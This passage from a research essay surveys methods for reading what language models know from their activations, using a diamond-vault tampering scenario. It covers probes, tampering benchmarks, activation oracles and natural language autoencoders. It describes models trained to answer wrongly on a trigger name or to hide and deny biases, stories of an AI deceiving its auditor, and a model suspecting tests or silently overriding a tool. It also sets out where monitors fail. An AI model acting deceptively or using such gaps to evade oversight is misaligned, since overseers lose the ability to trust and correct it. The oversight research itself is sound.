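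The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that the search will find them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and searched the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the searches produced probes that identified the added word perfectly.

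They also added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, and the searches learned her opinion instead of the review's. In another experiment the text only described her general views, and almost half the searches learned to predict what she would think about the topic. Similarly, if the vault's predictor represents what a person would conclude from the footage, it contains two consistent sets of answers, and nothing in the search favors the true one. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods based on consistency to have the same problem.

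### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

Labels work better when people trust them and the probe has to extend them to other cases. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training models to make systematic mistakes when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". In the addition task, for instance, with "Bob" in the prompt, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it rejects 45 + 32 = 77 and accepts 45 + 32 = 87. They trained each of eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models.

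They fitted linear probes only on Alice's questions. Such a probe could learn either which statements are true or what the model is about to answer, because for Alice these are the same. On Bob's questions they differ. Mallen and colleagues measured the result as a share of a gap:

share recovered = (AUC of probe − AUC of floor) / (AUC of ceiling − AUC of floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained and tested on Alice's questions with the correct answers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained it on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. It recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUC of 0.79 compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

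| Method | Share recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on pairs of opposite answers, with labels | 75% |
| Linear probe on the question alone, with labels | 68% |
| Consistency search on Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Consistency search on all questions | 15% |

The bottom row is a problem for methods without labels, because their supposed main advantage is that they can use questions nobody can answer. The choice of layer also mattered. Probes in the middle layers mostly still gave the true answer, but probes in later layers sometimes switched to the model's false answer.

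Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect only that something had changed. They took the probes' outputs at every layer for Alice's easy questions and measured how far the outputs for each new question fell from that pattern. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of 0.95. These detectors did worse on tasks where the model had barely learned Bob's mistakes, so they were probably detecting more than his name.

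This is good evidence that a probe trained on trusted answers can remain accurate when a model's output is false. However, these models were trained to answer correctly for Alice, so they had to keep the truth available. A model that predicts camera footage may never need to represent the diamond's location, and perfectly faked footage may contain no trace of it.

### Tampered measurements

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built a closer match to the vault. In their main test, the vault is a list in a short Python program and initially contains a "Diamond" object. A protector and a robber run several commands, and three measurements check whether the vault's contents shine like a diamond, are as hard as one and include the word "Diamond" when printed. In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but all three checks still pass.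 A hard rock left in the vault passes the hardness check, and the protector has rewritten the other two to always give the expected result.

A language model with 350 million parameters learned to predict the measurements from the program's text. Its training data had two parts:

- 5,000 trusted programs, made from simple commands that never fool the measurements.
- 20,000 untrusted programs, which also use more complicated commands. In 10% of them all three measurements wrongly indicate a diamond, and in 40% they do so rightly.

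The researchers withheld the true answers for the untrusted programs. They scored each method by its AUC for distinguishing programs with a real diamond from those with a successful fake.

One method uses failed tampering. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third does not, something has probably gone wrong, even if nobody knows what. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish programs whose measurements disagree in this way from trusted ones, then applied it to programs where all the measurements agree. Another method removes from the activations the direction that best indicates whether all the measurements look good, then fits a probe on the trusted programs. In the example with d and v, this would remove v and leave the probe with d.

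Four methods clearly beat simple baselines on the diamond programs. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about the remaining gap to a probe trained on the true answers, calling it large in one place and small in another. They also used three other tests:

- Stories about an AI that has to make a profit and may deceive its auditor. The probe for contradictory measurements did best but was far from perfect. A probe fitted only on the trusted stories scored below 0.5, so it ranked fakes above real successes more often than not.
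- Texts that a language model edits according to a list of conditions. The probe for contradictions beat the simple baselines but stayed well below a probe trained on the true answers.
- Programs that may pass their tests while being wrong. No method clearly improved on the baselines. This is the test closest to a task that engineers already face.

Failed tampering leaves strong evidence in the diamond programs and the stories, but not in the other two tests, which may explain some of the difference. To use this method, an owner would need several sensors and examples of attempts that fooled only some of them. A plan that fools every sensor might work through a different mechanism, one absent from the probe's training examples. Roger and colleagues also used fixed examples, whereas the vault's search could learn to find tampering that the probe misses.

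The hidden fact was also easier to work out than in the vault, because anyone who could follow the program line by line could tell whether the diamond was there. A successful readout would still help an owner who can't follow a long plan, but it would not show that the predictor keeps track of facts that its inputs leave uncertain.

### Systems that describe activations in words

A probe answers only one question, chosen in advance. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them. In one demonstration, a model had learned to help a user guess the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle revealed the word and the model's aim. It can be hard to tell where an oracle's answer comes from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may reconstruct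 the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that text. An overseer who already has the text could do the same without the oracle.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for questions. Their method uses two language models. One, the verbaliser, receives a list of activations h and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to produce the original activations, ĥ. Both models first practise on summaries of ordinary text, then train together to minimise

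‖h − ĥ‖²

In the finished systems, the descriptions were enough to reconstruct 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The training doesn't require anyone to label hidden facts.

The researchers, who work at Anthropic, used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt in English. The descriptions mentioned the foreign language long before the reply began, and suggested that the model took the user to be a native speaker of it. The researchers hadn't known that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. The descriptions led them to look for this particular fault, and they found it.

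In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and a separate analysis of the network supported this.

Most claims about what a model believes have no such confirmation. Descriptions often indicated that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested when its text gave no sign of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check this only indirectly: such descriptions were more common in tests than in real use, became rarer when the researchers made the situations more realistic, and changed as expected when the researchers steered the model's activations to alter its awareness of being tested. The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model has just processed, and longer training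 did not reduce them. Statements are right more often when they concern the general theme rather than details, and when they recur at several neighbouring tokens.

An overseer of the vault needs the kind of detail that is least reliable. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested one released system by checking which of two descriptions its reconstructor placed closer to the true activations. The system's own description was closer in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. It was closer in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons with a version that had one false claim added, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. "The diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is gone" also differ in a single claim. The test treats the system's own description as true, so any errors in it could lower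 the score. But a human overseer would not have the true activations for comparison.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, checked whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal facts that the model can't report when asked. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open model, texts by unnamed writers and asked for the writer's age group, native language or historical period. The model answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself for almost all of the 32 wordings they tried.

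The larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an overseer with a stronger model might not need the activations for such facts. The researchers also tried to find out whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, but neither longer training nor their improvements to the method helped. Scores for historical period fell late in training while the reconstruction of activations kept improving, perhaps because training rewards whatever helps the reconstructor, whether or not an overseer needs it.

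In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) had the model examine itself. They started from a version of Llama-3.3-70B that earlier researchers had trained to follow invented biases, such as mentioning the populations of countries, and to deny doing so. They then trained a small set of extra weights to review responses honestly. The review training covered other kinds of misbehaviour but none of the invented biases.

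| Reviewer | Biased responses flagged | Clean responses passed |
|---|---|---|
| The biased model without extra weights | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Extra weights active for the response and the review | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Extra weights active only for the review, trained on an ordinary model's responses | 78.0% | 91.5% |
| Extra weights active only for the review, trained on the biased model's responses | 96.6% | 78.0% |

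Half the responses in the test were biased, and the scores come from the best of two to four review prompts. The ordinary model shows how much a reviewer can detect from the text alone, so the extra weights brought out knowledge that the text didn't contain. This is the most direct success so far at extending labels to facts outside their range. But the model had learned the biases in training and could have recognised them in anyone's response. The diamond's position changes from plan to plan, so a reviewer of the vault would need what the predictor had worked out about that particular plan. The reviewers in the two bottom rows are closer to that case because they work from the activations that the model originally produced, but they are less accurate overall.

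### A tampered camera for a video generator

Experiments on video generators have addressed similar questions, but not this one. The IntPhys clips and the version of Rayworld with vanishing discs both hide objects for a while, but later footage shows what happened to them, whereas footage from the vault might never show this.

A direct test could use a simulated vault, where the program records the diamond's true position. Researchers would adapt a video generator to continue the footage from a few past frames and a planned series of actions. This need not be impractical, since Li, Wang and colleagues adapted six generators to a swinging lamp with about 5,200 simulated videos. Researchers would then fit a probe for "the diamond is there" on cases that people can judge, such as open thefts and clumsy tampering, and test it on sets of three plans that produce the same footage.

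| What the probe has learned to detect | No tampering | Photograph over the lens, diamond still there | Photograph over the lens, diamond gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond | Present | Present | Gone |
| What the footage shows | Present | Present | Present |
| Signs of tampering | Present | Gone | Gone |

The important comparison is between the two right-hand columns. If a study compared only honest footage with hidden thefts, a probe that detected only tampering would get a perfect score, even though it wouldn't show the owner whether the diamond is safe. The training cases should also exclude some methods of tampering entirely, so that the probe can't succeed by recognising a familiar method.

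If the probe failed, the researchers could fit another one on hidden thefts, using the simulator's labels. Success would mean that the activations contain the fact and that the original probe had learned something else from the visible cases. If the second probe failed too, the generator might not represent the theft at all, or might store it in a form that the probe can't extract. Adding plans that later uncover the lens would help distinguish these explanations, since the generator would then need the diamond's position to predict the footage.

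They would also need a comparison with a model that receives only the planned actions. If the plan includes a command to carry the diamond out, a simple program could find that command without using the generator. The activations would be worth reading only if they gave the answer for plans that such a model, or a person, could not follow.

### How many alarms would be right

Suppose such a probe catches 95% of tampered clips and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If 1% of 10,000 clips are tampered with, the results are as follows:

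| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tampered clips | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 genuine clips | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are right, or about 16%. For half of them to be right, the probe would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of genuine clips while still catching 95% of the tampered ones. The best reviewer that Dietz and colleagues trained has similar error rates, and at the same 1% rate of tampering, about 17% of its alarms would be right.

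A high AUC can hide this problem. Suppose the probe's scores for genuine and tampered clips follow bell curves of equal width. A detector that misclassifies 5% of each kind then has an AUC of 0.99. With an AUC of 0.95, which Mallen and colleagues reached for detecting Bob, a detector that flags 5% of genuine cases would catch about 75% of the others, and 13% of its alarms would be correct.

A given false alarm rate is harder to tolerate when a monitor checks often. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), a study of attacks on a surgical robot, considers a monitor that makes 15,850 decisions an hour. If it wrongly flagged 5% of normal moments, it would raise nearly 800 false alarms an hour.

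A probe with these error rates could still help the owner choose which clips to examine. A clip without an alarm has about a 0.05% chance of being tampered with, down from 1%, and the owner has to examine only 590 clips instead of 10,000. If a second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the probe's, both would flag 90 of the 100 tampered clips, and 78% of the clips flagged by both would be tampered with. Mallen and colleagues similarly argue that a readout can be useful even if it is no more accurate than other evidence, as long as its errors are different. Two probes fitted to the same labels and activations probably wouldn't meet that condition, but an extra sensor might, unless the plan had fooled it too.

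All these figures assume that somebody has measured the 95% rate on the kind of tampering the probe will face. For a tampering method nobody has thought of, the rate is unknown.
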